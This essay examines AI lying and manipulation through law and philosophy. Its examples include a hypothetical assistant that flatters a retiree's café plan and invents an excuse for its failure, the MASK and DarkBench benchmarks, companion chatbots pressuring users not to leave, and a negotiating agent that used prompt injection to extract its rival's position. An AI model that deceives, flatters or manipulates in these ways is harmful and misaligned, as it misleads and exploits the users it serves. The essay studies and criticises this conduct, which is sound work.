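Some lies seem right. A woman with advanced dementia asks every afternoon when her husband, who died nine years ago, will be home. If the nurse tells her he is dead, she grieves as if for the first time, forgets, and asks again the next day. A nurse who says he is running late has done nothing to be ashamed of. Breyer's opinion in *Alvarez* lists other useful falsehoods, including lies that protect someone's privacy, shield a person from prejudice or calm a crowd about to panic. Shiffrin also allows some of these, because she thinks the normal presumption that people are speaking truthfully is justifiably suspended in certain situations, such as when a murderer asks where his victim is hiding.

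Ordinary moral opinion supports the nurse. In experiments by Emma Levine and Maurice Schweitzer (*Are Liars Ethical?*, 2014), participants judged people who told lies that helped someone else to be more moral than people who told selfish truths. Anyone who holds that lying is always wrong would have to dismiss these judgments as sentimentality.

But Sissela Bok argued in *Lying* (1978) that liars overrate the good their lies do and overlook the harm, partly because they see the situation from their own side. A lie to spare someone's feelings also spares the liar an unpleasant conversation. The nurse's case is so strong because her patient can no longer do anything with the truth. Most people who ask for an honest opinion can still act on it, and that is usually why they asked.

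### The board-game café

Suppose a retired teacher wants to put $40,000 of savings into a board-game café. An AI assistant given her figures in a neutral question answers that the town is too small to support one, but when she shows it her plan, it tells her that the plan is terrific and that she is just the person to carry it out. She opens the café. Eight months later she asks why sales are a third of what she forecast, and the assistant makes up a reason, telling her that a change to a search engine has hidden the café from local customers.

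An AI system can't be sued, so any claim would be against the company behind it. But we can treat the assistant as if it were a human adviser to see what a law-bound agent could say.

| What the assistant says | What she does | Missing element | Fraud? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plan is terrific | Invests $40,000 | A definite statement of fact | Probably not |
| A search engine is hiding the café | Closes it that week, as she had already decided to | Reliance and loss | No |
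| A search engine is hiding the café | Spends $3,000 on online advertising | None, if the assistant meant her to act on it | Probably yes |

The praise is legally riskier than ordinary puffery, because courts sometimes treat a false opinion as fraud when the speaker has special knowledge and the listener has good reason to trust them. A paid consultant who said the same thing would therefore be taking a risk. Even so, it is harder to sue over the praise, which cost her $40,000, than over the excuse, which cost her $3,000. A law-bound agent could avoid the risk of a suit over the excuse by choosing one that gives her nothing to spend money on, such as the weather.

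Consumer law may cover some falsehoods that fraud law does not, because a regulator can often act against misleading business conduct without proving that the company meant to deceive or that a particular customer lost money. In October 2026 at least eight American states sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Associated Press' *Eight U.S. states are suing OpenAI* (2026) reports that they accuse the company of breaking state consumer protection laws by hurting children and deceiving adults. If courts accept the argument about adults, some falsehoods that don't meet the legal test for fraud could become unlawful when a commercial chatbot produces them.

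### Measuring whether models lie

The café example assumed that the assistant knew what it said was false, which researchers can test. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) noticed in *The MASK Benchmark* that many supposed tests of honesty in language models measure accuracy, meaning how many facts a model gets right. Accuracy differs from honesty because a model can know the facts and lie about them, or get them wrong in good faith.

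MASK therefore tests the model on the same fact under different conditions. Each of its 1,500 examples uses a checkable fact, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. A "pressure prompt" puts the model in a realistic situation that rewards a false answer, such as writing a press statement, without telling it outright to lie. Separate neutral questions, repeated to check for consistency, establish what the model "believes", which the paper defines as the stable answers it gives without pressure. The model lies when its statement under pressure contradicts its belief, and is inaccurate when its belief is false. Evasive answers don't count as lies, and neither do cases where the model has no consistent belief.

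Ren and colleagues tested 30 widely used models. Among the leading ones, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied least often, in 26.6% of examples, and xAI's Grok 2 lied most often, in 63%. OpenAI's GPT-4o lied in 44.5%, although its beliefs were accurate in 78.6%. Every model was explicitly honest in fewer than half the examples. When the researchers removed the pressure and asked GPT-4o whether it had lied earlier, its answer matched their verdict 83.6% of the time.

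Models trained with more computing power were more accurate (rank correlation 0.87) but, if anything, less honest (−0.60). The negative correlation is partly due to small models often having no consistent belief to contradict, and it weakens when those cases are excluded. The safer conclusion is that greater capability did not make models more honest. Adding an instruction to be honest helped two small models somewhat, but they still lied often.

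These models date from early 2025 and are several generations behind the current ones, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often today's assistants lie. Researchers have since used the benchmark to test remedies. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), for example, tests a way of adjusting a model's internal activity while it runs.

MASK also leaves out some of the same things as the law. It tests only explicit falsehoods about verifiable facts, so it excludes opinions and omissions. It could detect a lie like the invented story about the search engine, but not one like the praise for the café, and an answer like Bronston's wouldn't count as a lie either.

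### Saying that it is a machine

Legislators have singled out one lie, the pretence that a chatbot is a person. *Article 50* of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with an AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, the notice must come at the start of the first interaction, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

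American law on this comes mostly from the states. The table draws on Eichen and Leong's *Chatbot Laws* (2026) and the law firm Wiley Rein's *State Chatbot Laws Are Moving From Transparency to Risk Management*. "Companion" laws cover chatbots that can maintain something like a relationship with a user, and some are broad enough to include general-purpose assistants.

| State | Systems covered | When users must get notice | Applies from |
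|---|---|---|---|
| Utah | Consumer chatbots | On a clear request; without one in some high-risk services | May 2025, in its current form |
| Maine | Bots in trade with consumers | If a reasonable consumer could think the bot human | September 2025 |
| New York | Companion chatbots | Always | 5 November 2025 |
| California | Companion chatbots | If a reasonable person could be misled | 1 January 2026 |
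| Rhode Island, Washington | Companion chatbots | Always | 1 January 2027 |
| Oregon | Companion chatbots | If a reasonable person could be misled | 1 January 2027 |
| Colorado | Conversational AI open to the public | Always | 1 January 2027 |
| Georgia | Companion chatbots | Always | 1 July 2027 |
| Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska | Conversational AI open to the public | If a reasonable person could be misled | 1 July 2027 |

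Connecticut also has a companion law. Wiley Rein gives its date as 1 October 2026, but Eichen and Leong give 1 January 2027.

A chatbot may still claim to be human despite a notice at the top of the screen. Connecticut and Washington require operators to take reasonable measures against such claims, even when a user asks outright. New York has gone further for children. Levy (2026) reports in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* that Governor Kathy Hochul signed a law on 28 October 2026 that takes effect on 1 January. It forbids companion chatbots to suggest to anyone under 18 that they are real people with emotions, opinions or an actual relationship with the child.

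None of these rules requires anyone to prove that a user lost money. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) notes that some state disclosure laws apply whether or not the use of AI is material or consumers expect a human. So legislators can drop the elements of fraud when they target a particular lie. But here they targeted lies about whether the speaker is human, and the café owner knew all along that she was talking to a machine.

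The rules also do little for people outside the conversation. Under the Commission's guidance, the European duty to give notice applies only when an AI communicates with a person without a human intermediary. If a man has an AI assistant write a cruel letter and mails it to his sister himself, that duty doesn't require anyone to tell her that an AI wrote it.

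## Manipulation that falls short of fraud

On the day of her mother's funeral, a woman writes to her mother's phone company to close the account, and the company's AI assistant closes it. At eleven that night, the assistant messages her that the company will delete her mother's voicemail greeting and saved messages in thirty days. She can download them free from the account page, or the company will store them for $15 a month on a two-year plan. She signs up for the plan from bed.

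Everything in the message is true, and it doesn't mislead her the way Bronston misled the creditor's lawyer. But the assistant used sales records to choose when to send it. Bereaved customers mostly buy the plan if the offer comes on the night they close an account, and mostly use the free download if it comes a week later. If the message wrongs her, the wrong is manipulation, which is influence that bypasses a person's reasoning or exploits weaknesses in it, whether or not the influencer says anything false.

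### Three accounts of one message

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *The Ethics of Influence* (2016), counts an influence as manipulative to the extent that it doesn't sufficiently engage or appeal to a person's capacity for reflective choice. The wording of the message does fairly well on this test, since it gives her the deadline, the price and the free alternative, but the timing does badly because she gets those facts when she is least able to think about them. So the message is somewhat manipulative, and how manipulative depends on how much engagement counts as sufficient.

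The philosopher Robert Noggle gives a sharper answer in *Manipulative Actions* (1996), which compares beliefs, desires and emotions to levers. On his account, a manipulator tries to move another person's levers away from where the manipulator thinks they ought to be. He later defined manipulation more simply as trying to get people to make a mistake. The woman's mistake is to treat a thirty-day deadline as if it ran out that night, not to grieve or to want to keep her mother's voice, and the company profits from that mistake. Noggle's account is harder to apply to machines, because an assistant that learned its timing from sales data may have no view about how she ought to think. We would then have to look at the people who told it to maximise sales and left it to find out how.

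*Online Manipulation* (2019), by Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, defines manipulation as hidden influence that exploits weak points in someone's decision-making. Here the sender hides the reason for sending the message at that hour. If the message had explained that customers buy more on the night of a funeral, it would no longer be manipulative by this definition, and it would probably sell fewer plans.

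Secrecy is a useful test for manipulation, but it can't be essential. A father who tells his grown-up daughter every Sunday that he will probably be dead by Christmas is manipulating her, and she knows it. Noggle's account counts this as manipulation whether or not she sees through it, because the father is trying to make her feel guiltier than she has reason to.

### Is all persuasion manipulation?

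The phone company could reply that every persuader uses psychology. Florists advertise before Mother's Day, and charities show one hungry child instead of a table of figures. If using knowledge of people's feelings is manipulation, then everybody manipulates, and nobody can say which persuasion is acceptable and which isn't.

But relying on someone's feelings is different from relying on her to reason badly. A friend who waits until morning to give her bad news also times the message by what he knows of her psychology, so that she hears it when she can cope with it. One way to tell the two apart is to ask whether the persuader would be sorry if she took a night to think before deciding. The phone company would be sorry, and its records show why.

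Some cases, including much ordinary advertising, will still be hard to classify. Others are clear, and the law can deal with them without an exact boundary, as courts do when they convict people of dangerous rather than careless driving. Lawmakers still have reason to be cautious, because a vague ban could frighten honest sellers and, in politics, would let a government decide whose appeals were manipulative. They have mostly responded by requiring something besides manipulation, such as a relationship of trust, a false impression or serious harm. If a required element is missing, a law-bound agent is free to manipulate people.

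### Undue influence

The oldest of these rules lets a court undo a gift or contract that one person obtained by abusing influence over another. English courts recognise two kinds of undue influence. A claimant who alleges actual undue influence must prove that the other party used improper pressure. A claimant who relies on presumed undue influence must prove certain facts about the relationship and the transaction, and the other party then has to show that the claimant acted freely.

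*Allcard v Skinner* (1887) is the classic case of the second kind. Miss Allcard joined an Anglican sisterhood, took vows of poverty and obedience, and gave its superior, Miss Skinner, about £7,000. The rules forbade her to seek outside advice without permission. Nobody had bullied her, and Miss Skinner kept nothing for herself. The Court of Appeal still held that the gifts had been open to challenge, because a woman under such a vow could not be presumed to have decided freely. Lord Justice Lindley said the courts' business was to protect people from being victimised by others, not from their own folly. Miss Allcard lost, however, because she had waited about six years after leaving the sisterhood to ask for the money back.

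In *Royal Bank of Scotland v Etridge (No 2)* (2001), the House of Lords restated the test for undue influence while deciding eight appeals, most of them about wives who had pledged their homes for their husbands' business debts. The presumption of undue influence requires a relationship of trust and a transaction that calls for explanation. For some relationships, such as doctor and patient, the law takes the trust for granted. Lord Nicholls said that it would be absurd to suspect every child's Christmas present to a parent, and that some exaggeration is natural when a husband talks about his business prospects. A bank that knows a wife is guaranteeing her husband's debts must take reasonable steps to see that she understands the risk, normally by having a solicitor explain it to her without the husband present.

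None of this helps the woman with the voicemail plan, because she had no special trust in the phone company and a $15 subscription needs no explaining. The doctrine would better fit the case of a lonely man who confides in a companion chatbot for a year and then gives its maker $50,000, though a court would have to decide whether trust in a machine counts as trust in the company behind it. An agent that knew the cases could try to avoid the doctrine by asking him for $40 a month instead. Because the remedy is to undo a transaction, a court can do nothing for him under this doctrine if he has lost only time.

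### Deception and dark patterns

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission's 1983 policy statement treats a practice as deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers about something material when they are acting reasonably in the circumstances. Unlike fraud, deception in this sense requires neither intent nor loss. If a seller aims at a particular group, the Commission asks how the practice would affect an ordinary member of that group. The statement's example is the terminally ill, who may be especially susceptible to exaggerated claims about cures. So a seller who made exaggerated claims to the bereaved could not defend itself by arguing that calmer people would have seen through them. But the practice must still be misleading, and the voicemail offer is accurate.

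The Commission's largest cases about dark patterns, interface designs that steer people into choices they didn't mean to make, rested mainly on its separate power over unfair practices and, against Amazon, on a statute about online subscriptions. In 2022 Epic Games agreed to pay $245 million for refunds over buttons in the game Fortnite arranged so confusingly that players could buy things by accident. In 2025 Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion over claims that it had signed people up for Prime without their consent and made cancelling needlessly hard. Both cases were about charging people who hadn't agreed to pay, whereas the woman in bed did agree.

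Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act forbids online platforms from designing or running their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users, or otherwise materially impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions. It sets no threshold of harm, but it applies only to online platforms, roughly services that publish what their users post, and exempts most small firms. As the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains, Article 25 also excludes anything already covered by the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive or the EU's data protection law. The directive covers nearly everything businesses do to sell to consumers, which leaves little for Article 25 to govern.

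The 2005 directive itself comes closest of these laws to describing the voicemail message. It prohibits aggressive selling and requires courts to consider the timing of a practice and whether the trader exploited a specific misfortune grave enough to impair the consumer's judgment. But the practice must also involve harassment, coercion or undue influence, and the directive defines undue influence as using a position of power to apply pressure. One polite message with a free alternative probably isn't pressure, though ten might be.

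### Article 5 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act has banned two kinds of manipulation since February 2025. Article 5(1)(a) covers manipulative techniques, and Article 5(1)(b) covers the exploitation of vulnerable people. A practice is banned only if it meets every element of one of these provisions.

| Element | Part | What it lets through |
|---|---|---|
| The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | (a) | Arguably, clinging language that a model picked up in training without anyone intending it |
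| The system exploits a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation | (b) | Taking advantage of an adult's grief or infatuation |
| The objective or effect is to distort behaviour materially | Both | Influence that barely changes what people do |
| The distortion comes from appreciably impairing the ability to make an informed decision | (a) | Guilt and pressure on someone who has all the facts |
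| The person takes a decision they would not otherwise have taken | (a) | Pressure towards something they would have done anyway |
| Significant harm results or is reasonably likely | Both | Small losses of money or time |

The company's sales records would help a regulator with part (a), since they suggest that most customers would not have bought the plan a week later. It is less clear that the timing impaired her ability to make an informed decision. The case would probably fail on the harm element, because $360 over two years is a nuisance to most people and not a significant harm. Part (a) also mentions harm to a group of persons, so a regulator might argue that small losses add up over 100,000 bereaved customers, but the wording does not settle whether losses can be combined in this way.

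Part (b) doesn't require any particular technique or an uninformed decision, so it is easier to apply to children and people with dementia. It doesn't protect most adults who are only temporarily vulnerable. In its 2025 guidelines on the bans, the European Commission excludes loneliness from part (b) because anybody can be lonely, but says that part (a) may apply.

### When users say goodbye

Companion apps, which offer chatbots as friends or partners, earn more when people use them for longer. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied what these chatbots do when a user tries to leave. An app can detect that a user is about to leave when the user says goodbye. In three sets of conversations, between 11.5% and 23.2% contained a goodbye, and the share rose as conversations got longer.

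The researchers then tested six apps, 200 times each. OpenAI's GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the chatbot and said goodbye. Two people classified the replies to the goodbyes. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of replies were manipulative, ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz, with Replika at 31%. The sixth app, Flourish, which promotes well-being and belongs to a public benefit corporation, produced no manipulative replies.

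To test whether the tactics work, the researchers had 1,161 American adults talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot answered each person with either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative replies, and they could then leave or keep talking for up to ten minutes.

| Tactic | Reply in the experiment | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Average messages after goodbye | Average seconds after goodbye |
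|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | A kind farewell | – | 0.23 | 16 |
| Fear of missing out | It has "one more thing" to say | 15.5% | 3.60 | 98 |
| Restraint | It grabs the user's arm, in words | 13.4% | 1.59 | 63 |
| Pressure to respond | It complains of getting no answer | 19.8% | 1.46 | 55 |
| Premature exit | "You're leaving already?" | 34.2% | 0.98 | 43 |
| Emotional neglect | It needs the user and exists only for them | 21.1% | 0.93 | 42 |
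| Ignoring the goodbye | Not tested | 3.2% | – | – |

(The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used more than one tactic.)

Anger explained the extra messages for all five tactics, and curiosity also explained them for the hint at something unsaid, but enjoyment did not explain them. In the 250 continued conversations the researchers read, about three quarters of users said again that they wanted to leave. Many were polite about it, and one offered to come back after eight.

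A second experiment, with 1,160 people, found that the hint worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen. In a third, 1,137 people read one of the replies and rated how they would react. Being grabbed or begged to stay made them much more inclined to give up the app, so a company following these results would drop the begging. It would still keep the hint, which did not have this effect, although people rated it as more manipulative than a neutral farewell.

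The effects are real but small in absolute terms, at most about a minute and a half in one paid session with an unfamiliar chatbot. The study can't show how a year of such goodbyes would affect someone who loves the chatbot. The apps may also have changed since 2025.

### DarkBench

General-purpose chatbots can also manipulate their users. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models from five companies on 660 prompts, written with the help of language models, that were meant to draw out six kinds of behaviour. Three of the 14 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o) also judged whether each of the 9,240 replies showed the behaviour. This could have biased the ratings towards the judges' own model families. On whether models favoured their developer's products, the Gemini judge did rate Gemini models more leniently than the other two judges did.

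The judges found it in 48% of replies on average. The rate was 79% for "sneaking" (changing the meaning of a text when asked to summarise or rephrase it), 77% for "user retention" (cultivating a false friendship), 55% for harmful output, 35% for posing as human, 29% for favouring the developer's own products and 13% for sycophancy (bending the truth to suit the user's opinions). Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest overall rate, 30%, and GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B had the highest, 61%.

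These figures don't measure how often models manipulate people in ordinary use, because the researchers designed the prompts to provoke manipulation. Harmful output, such as advice on committing a crime, isn't manipulation of the user. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones may do better or worse. The differences between developers are more informative, because the researchers gave every model the same prompts. Those differences suggest that a company can train its models to do much less of this.

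### Which tactics the rules would reach

De Freitas and colleagues write that the farewell tactics fit the Federal Trade Commission staff's description of dark patterns and the AI Act's language about manipulation. But a staff report doesn't prohibit anything, and the AI Act's ban requires significant harm, a condition that Kran and colleagues also leave out when they describe it. A delay of ninety-eight seconds is not significant harm, though months of such tactics might be if a regulator could prove that they caused a user to stop seeing friends.

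Rules against deception reach further, but only where something is false. A chatbot that says it has one more thing to tell the user, when it has nothing, has misled them. The American test could cover that if the false promise was likely to affect how people use the app. A law-bound agent would comply by always having something to say. A chatbot's claim to need the user is also false, and an app that markets itself to lonely people can't assume they will discount it. Favouring the developer's products is deceptive if it relies on false comparisons, and a distorted summary may be deceptive if the company advertises accurate summaries. The tactic the apps used most, with lines such as "You're leaving already?", is also the safest in law because it states nothing false.

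In Europe, a rule on aggressive practices might cover a chatbot that kept ignoring users' goodbyes or pleading with them to stay. Consumer law protects people's decisions about transactions, and the Commission's new proposal states that continuing to use a service is such a decision. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) describes this as clarifying how lawyers already read the directive, so the need for a decision about a transaction is a smaller obstacle than it looks. Enforcement is a bigger one. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) notes that existing law often prohibits deceptive design already, but that requiring regulators to prove unfairness through complex assessments has not stopped it from spreading.

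The European Commission proposed the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) on 11 November 2026. It would replace the 2005 directive with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. Parliament and the member states' governments still have to agree on it, and it would apply twelve months after entering into force. It would extend a ban much like Article 25's to every trader with an online interface, with fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover in some cases, and it would ban ten dark patterns in all circumstances. Punto Informatico's *Digital Fairness Act* summarises a leaked draft in which one of the ten was constant pressure on consumers to change a choice they had already made. That could describe a chatbot that pleads with users to stay after every goodbye, if its replies count as part of the interface.

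The proposal might also help the woman with the voicemail plan, because the general ban has no harm threshold and the new definition of vulnerable consumers includes people who have suffered a grave misfortune. In 2025 the Commission consulted on advertising that, in the law firm Lewis Silkin's (2025) summary, exploits "personal problems, financial challenges or negative mental states". According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the Commission's impact assessment favoured a ban on personalised advertising of this kind, but the proposal's article on advertising doesn't contain one. Children would get more protection under a separate proposal, the EU KIDS Act, which would require companion chatbots open to minors to avoid simulating relationships in ways likely to make minors emotionally dependent (Roeingh, 2026, *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*).

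These consumer rules bind businesses, so they don't apply when one relative manipulates another. A man could ask a law-bound agent to go through his aunt's messages, work out which evening she is loneliest, and draft an affectionate, truthful request for $500. If she relied on him to manage her money, an English court might well undo a gift of her house to him, but it would be unlikely to question the $500.

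## Bluffing, silence and hard bargaining

In *On Duties* (44 BC), Cicero imagines a merchant who sails from Alexandria to Rhodes with a cargo of grain. The Rhodians are starving and will pay almost anything for it. On the way, the merchant has seen other grain ships heading for the same harbour, and if he mentions them, the price will drop before he can sell his grain. He is a good man who would tell the Rhodians if he thought silence was wrong, but he isn't sure that it is.

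Cicero has two Stoic philosophers debate the case. Antipater thinks the merchant should tell his customers everything he knows, because human beings belong to one community and owe it to each other to look after the common interest. Diogenes of Babylon thinks a seller must declare whatever defects the law requires and tell no lies, and may then get the best price he can. He says that keeping quiet about something isn't the same as concealing it, just as a seller who doesn't tell his customers the nature of the gods isn't concealing it from them, even though knowing it would do them more good than cheap wheat.

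Cicero sided with Antipater. He thought silence becomes concealment when someone, for his own profit, keeps others from knowing something they have an interest in knowing. This answers the joke about the gods, since the merchant doesn't profit from his buyers' ignorance of theology. But it is very broad as a rule for trade, because it also covers ordinary bargain hunting, such as buying a first edition from a box of old paperbacks without telling the stallholder what it is.

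### Tobacco at New Orleans

The same question reached the U.S. Supreme Court in *Laidlaw v. Organ* (1817). A British blockade during the War of 1812 had kept tobacco prices in New Orleans low. In February 1815 a merchant named Hector Organ learned, shortly before the public did, that the war was over. He immediately went to Peter Laidlaw & Co. and bought 111 hogsheads of tobacco, weighing 120,715 pounds, for $7,544.69, or six and a quarter cents a pound. The firm's representative asked whether there was any news that might raise the price, and nothing in the record shows that Organ answered. After the news became public, tobacco rose by 30 to 50 per cent, and the firm took its hogsheads back.

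Chief Justice John Marshall, writing for the U.S. Supreme Court, held that Organ had no duty to share the news. He thought the opposite rule would be hard to limit when both sides could have learned the news equally easily. But he added that each party must take care "not to say anything tending to impose upon the other", and the Court sent the case back for a jury to decide whether Organ had said any such thing. Organ could stay silent, but he committed fraud if he answered the question by denying that he knew of any news.

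### Let the buyer beware

In general, neither side has to volunteer what the other doesn't know. Lawyers call this rule *caveat emptor*, "let the buyer beware", though in Laidlaw the seller was the one who needed to beware. In 1942 the highest court of Massachusetts applied the rule to a savings bank that sold a man a house without mentioning its termites. The judges worried that if the bank was liable, every buyer who kept quiet about a hidden virtue in what he was buying would be liable too.

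The rule has exceptions, most of which can arise in the sale of a house with a wet basement. An owner who says that she had the basement waterproofed in 2019, but omits that it flooded in 2021, has told a half-truth, which counts as a false statement. If she paints over the water stain, she has actively concealed the defect, which courts treat much like lying about it. Even if she does neither, many American states now require her to disclose a serious latent defect, one that a buyer couldn't find by a reasonable inspection. In 1960, Washington State's highest court held that a seller had to disclose termites on this basis. If the owner is also the buyer's lawyer or trustee, she has a fiduciary duty to tell him everything that matters to the sale. Statutes add specific duties, such as the American rule that sellers of most homes built before 1978 must disclose any lead paint they know about.

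Exceptions like these tend to be made after someone has behaved badly and got away with it. Cicero tells of a banker in Syracuse who, to get a high price for a seaside garden, paid the local fishermen to work in front of it on the day the buyer came to dinner, as if they always fished there. The buyer had no remedy because Roman law did not yet let people sue for that kind of fraud.

Countries also differ on when a party may stay silent. Since 2016 the French civil code has required a party to disclose any information it has that is decisive for the other's consent, if the other is legitimately unaware of it. The duty doesn't cover estimates of what the thing is worth. The common law has exceptions to the right to stay silent, and what a party may still withhold is mostly news about the market, such as which ships are coming, who else is buying, or whether the war is over.

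### Kronman's argument for silence

The best-known argument for protecting people who profit from such news comes from the legal scholar Anthony Kronman's *Mistake, Disclosure, Information, and the Law of Contracts* (1978). He distinguished information that people go to some expense to acquire from information they come across by chance. Suppose a mining company spends $2 million surveying farmland from the air and finds signs of copper under one farm. If it must tell the farmer before making an offer, the farmer will ask for the value of the copper, and the company won't recover the cost of the survey, let alone of earlier ones that found nothing. It will stop looking for copper, and the deposits will go unmined.

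Someone who overhears the same news on a bus would have had it anyway, so requiring them to disclose it discourages nothing useful. Homeowners mostly learn about their termites by living with them, so Kronman could defend the mining company's silence without defending the homeowners'.

The usual objection is that some costly information is worth a lot to its owner and almost nothing to anybody else. The economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out in 1971 that knowing something slightly before everyone else can be very profitable. Organ's news was of that kind. His hearing of the peace early did not lead anyone to grow more tobacco, and if the law rewards such head starts, merchants will spend money trying to get the news first. The Rhodian case is more mixed. The hope of a high price makes merchants hurry to a famine, but hungry people could have made good use of the news that more grain was on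 its way.

Kronman's argument is also about which rule a legal system should have. Even if it shows that the law should let the mining company keep quiet, it leaves open whether buying the farm for the price of pasture would be decent. The argument also weakens as information gets cheaper to gather. An AI agent that can read the public records on ten thousand farms for a few dollars needs little reward for doing so, but ten thousand farmers can lose money if it keeps quiet about what it finds.

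### Lying about one's price

A bargainer cannot rely on silence for long, because someone will eventually ask what he would really pay. The worst price a party would accept is its reservation price, and people routinely lie about it.

The American Bar Association's Model Rules, on which most American states base their rules for lawyers, forbid lawyers from knowingly making a false statement of material fact to a third person (Rule 4.1). But under comment 2 to that rule, estimates of value and "a party's intentions as to an acceptable settlement of a claim" ordinarily don't count as statements of material fact. A lawyer whose client would take $50,000 can therefore say that the client won't take less than $80,000.

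In the everyday sense of the word, that number is the most material fact in a negotiation. The comment relies on the convention that experienced negotiators expect such statements to be false and discount them. It also has a practical reason, which is that people change their minds while they haggle and it is very hard to prove afterwards what somebody would have accepted. The comment concerns professional discipline, but courts deciding fraud claims usually reach the same result because the listener wasn't entitled to rely on what was said.

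The convention doesn't cover invented facts. In 1952 a Massachusetts court let a tenant sue a landlord who had got him to pay a higher rent by making up a rival's offer. The law tolerates a bluff like "I won't take less than $800", but saying "Someone else has offered me $800" when nobody has can be fraud.

In *Is Business Bluffing Ethical?* (1968), Albert Carr, a business writer who had advised President Truman, excused much more than bluffing about price. He compared business to poker, where nobody thinks worse of a player for bluffing because everyone at the table knows the game. Carr argued that a company that obeys the law is likewise playing by the rules and needn't answer to the morality of private life.

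Carr's comparison of business to poker seems right for two professional negotiators haggling over a price. Neither takes the other's "final offer" as a sincere report, so it is barely an assertion. But poker players choose to sit down, and they can lose only what they put on the table. Carr used the same reasoning to excuse firms that sold master keys for cars by mail order to anyone who sent money, which no federal law prevented. The people whose cars were stolen with those keys had never agreed to play. Someone who sells a piano once in her life and believes what the buyer tells her hasn't agreed to play either.

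### Selling a piano

Suppose that this woman is moving abroad. She would take $600 for the piano, because a dealer has offered her that, and the buyer would pay up to $1,000. Any price in between leaves both of them better off, and the $400 between the two figures is the surplus they have to divide. Suppose also, to keep the sums simple, that they always settle halfway between *s*, the least she would take, and *b*, the most she believes he would pay:

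price = (*s* + *b*) / 2

If neither side uses any bargaining tactics, the price is $800 and each of them gains $200. Suppose a law-bound agent bargains for the buyer. It has three opportunities. First, it can tell the seller that the buyer won't go above $700, and she may believe it. Second, it has read in the minutes of a public meeting that a nearby school will pay $900 for a piano next week, and she doesn't know this. Third, her advertisement says that the piano must be gone by Saturday. The dealer's offer runs out on Thursday, and after that she would have to pay $150 to have the piano hauled away, so her minimum drops to minus $150.

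| What the agent does | *s* | *b* | Price | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bargains without any of the three | $600 | $1,000 | $800 | $200 |
| Bluffs about the buyer's maximum | $600 | $700 | $650 | $350 |
| Tells her about the school | $900 | $1,000 | $950 | $50 |
| Waits until Friday | −$150 | $1,000 | $425 | $575 |
| Waits until Friday and bluffs | −$150 | $700 | $275 | $725 |

Keeping quiet about the school is worth $150 to the buyer, the difference between $950 and $800. The bluff is worth the same, and the delay is worth $375. None of these tactics improves the piano or brings it to someone who wants it more, so she loses whatever he gains. A bluff can also destroy a deal. If the dealer had offered her $750, she would have sold to the dealer, believing that the buyer couldn't match it, and a surplus of $250 would have been lost.

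In most American states the agent would probably have broken no law. The bluff is about a reservation price, the school's plans are information about the market, and the agent didn't create her deadline. If she asked whether anyone else was paying more, a plain "no" would be a lie about a material fact, but the agent could change the subject by remarking that the lid is scratched.

The bluff is the easiest of the three tactics to forgive, since the seller can bluff back. Waiting is the nastiest, because the buyer wanted the piano on Monday and the agent waited until the seller lost her only other offer, so that she would have no one else to sell to.

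### Agents at the table

Haggling takes time and some nerve, so most people don't bother over small sums. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of bargaining between firms and their suppliers, notes that automation makes it worthwhile to negotiate contracts too small for a person to handle individually. It also notes that gains and systematic errors then multiply across transactions.

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition, led by researchers at MIT, in which 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote instructions for a negotiating agent. Every agent ran on the same model, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, and negotiated with every other agent over the price of a chair, the terms of a lease and a job offer, for a total of about 120,000 negotiations. Agents with warm instructions reached agreement more often but got less out of the deals they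 made, while agents with dominant instructions got more out of theirs.

The agent that claimed the most value for itself cheated, or at least did something that has no close human equivalent. It hid commands in its messages (a "prompt injection") that made the other agent reveal its bargaining position, then pressed for exactly those terms. The law on this is unsettled, though fraud and unauthorised access to a computer are plausible charges. The other agents rated it among the worst 4 per cent to deal with, and because the rankings counted those ratings, it didn't win overall. The entry with the best combined result prepared thoroughly before each negotiation and guarded its notes. It closed 81 per cent of its deals and ranked high on both value claimed and the other side's satisfaction.

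In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents traded real belongings for real money. In December 2025, 69 of the company's employees told Claude what they wanted to sell and buy, received a budget of $100 each, and let their agents trade without supervision. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The researchers also ran three shadow markets with the same people and goods. In two of these, each person had a 50% chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5, a weaker model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5.

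On average, an Opus agent sold the same item for $2.68 more than a Haiku agent did and paid $2.45 less when buying, in a market where the median price was $12. A broken folding bike sold for $65 when Opus represented its owner and $38 when Haiku did, to the same buyer. People didn't notice the difference, rating deals made by Opus at 4.05 and deals made by Haiku at 4.06 on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. The participants were a small group of colleagues, but *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), an experiment with agents for consumers and sellers, also found that people with weaker agents lose significant amounts of money to people with stronger ones.

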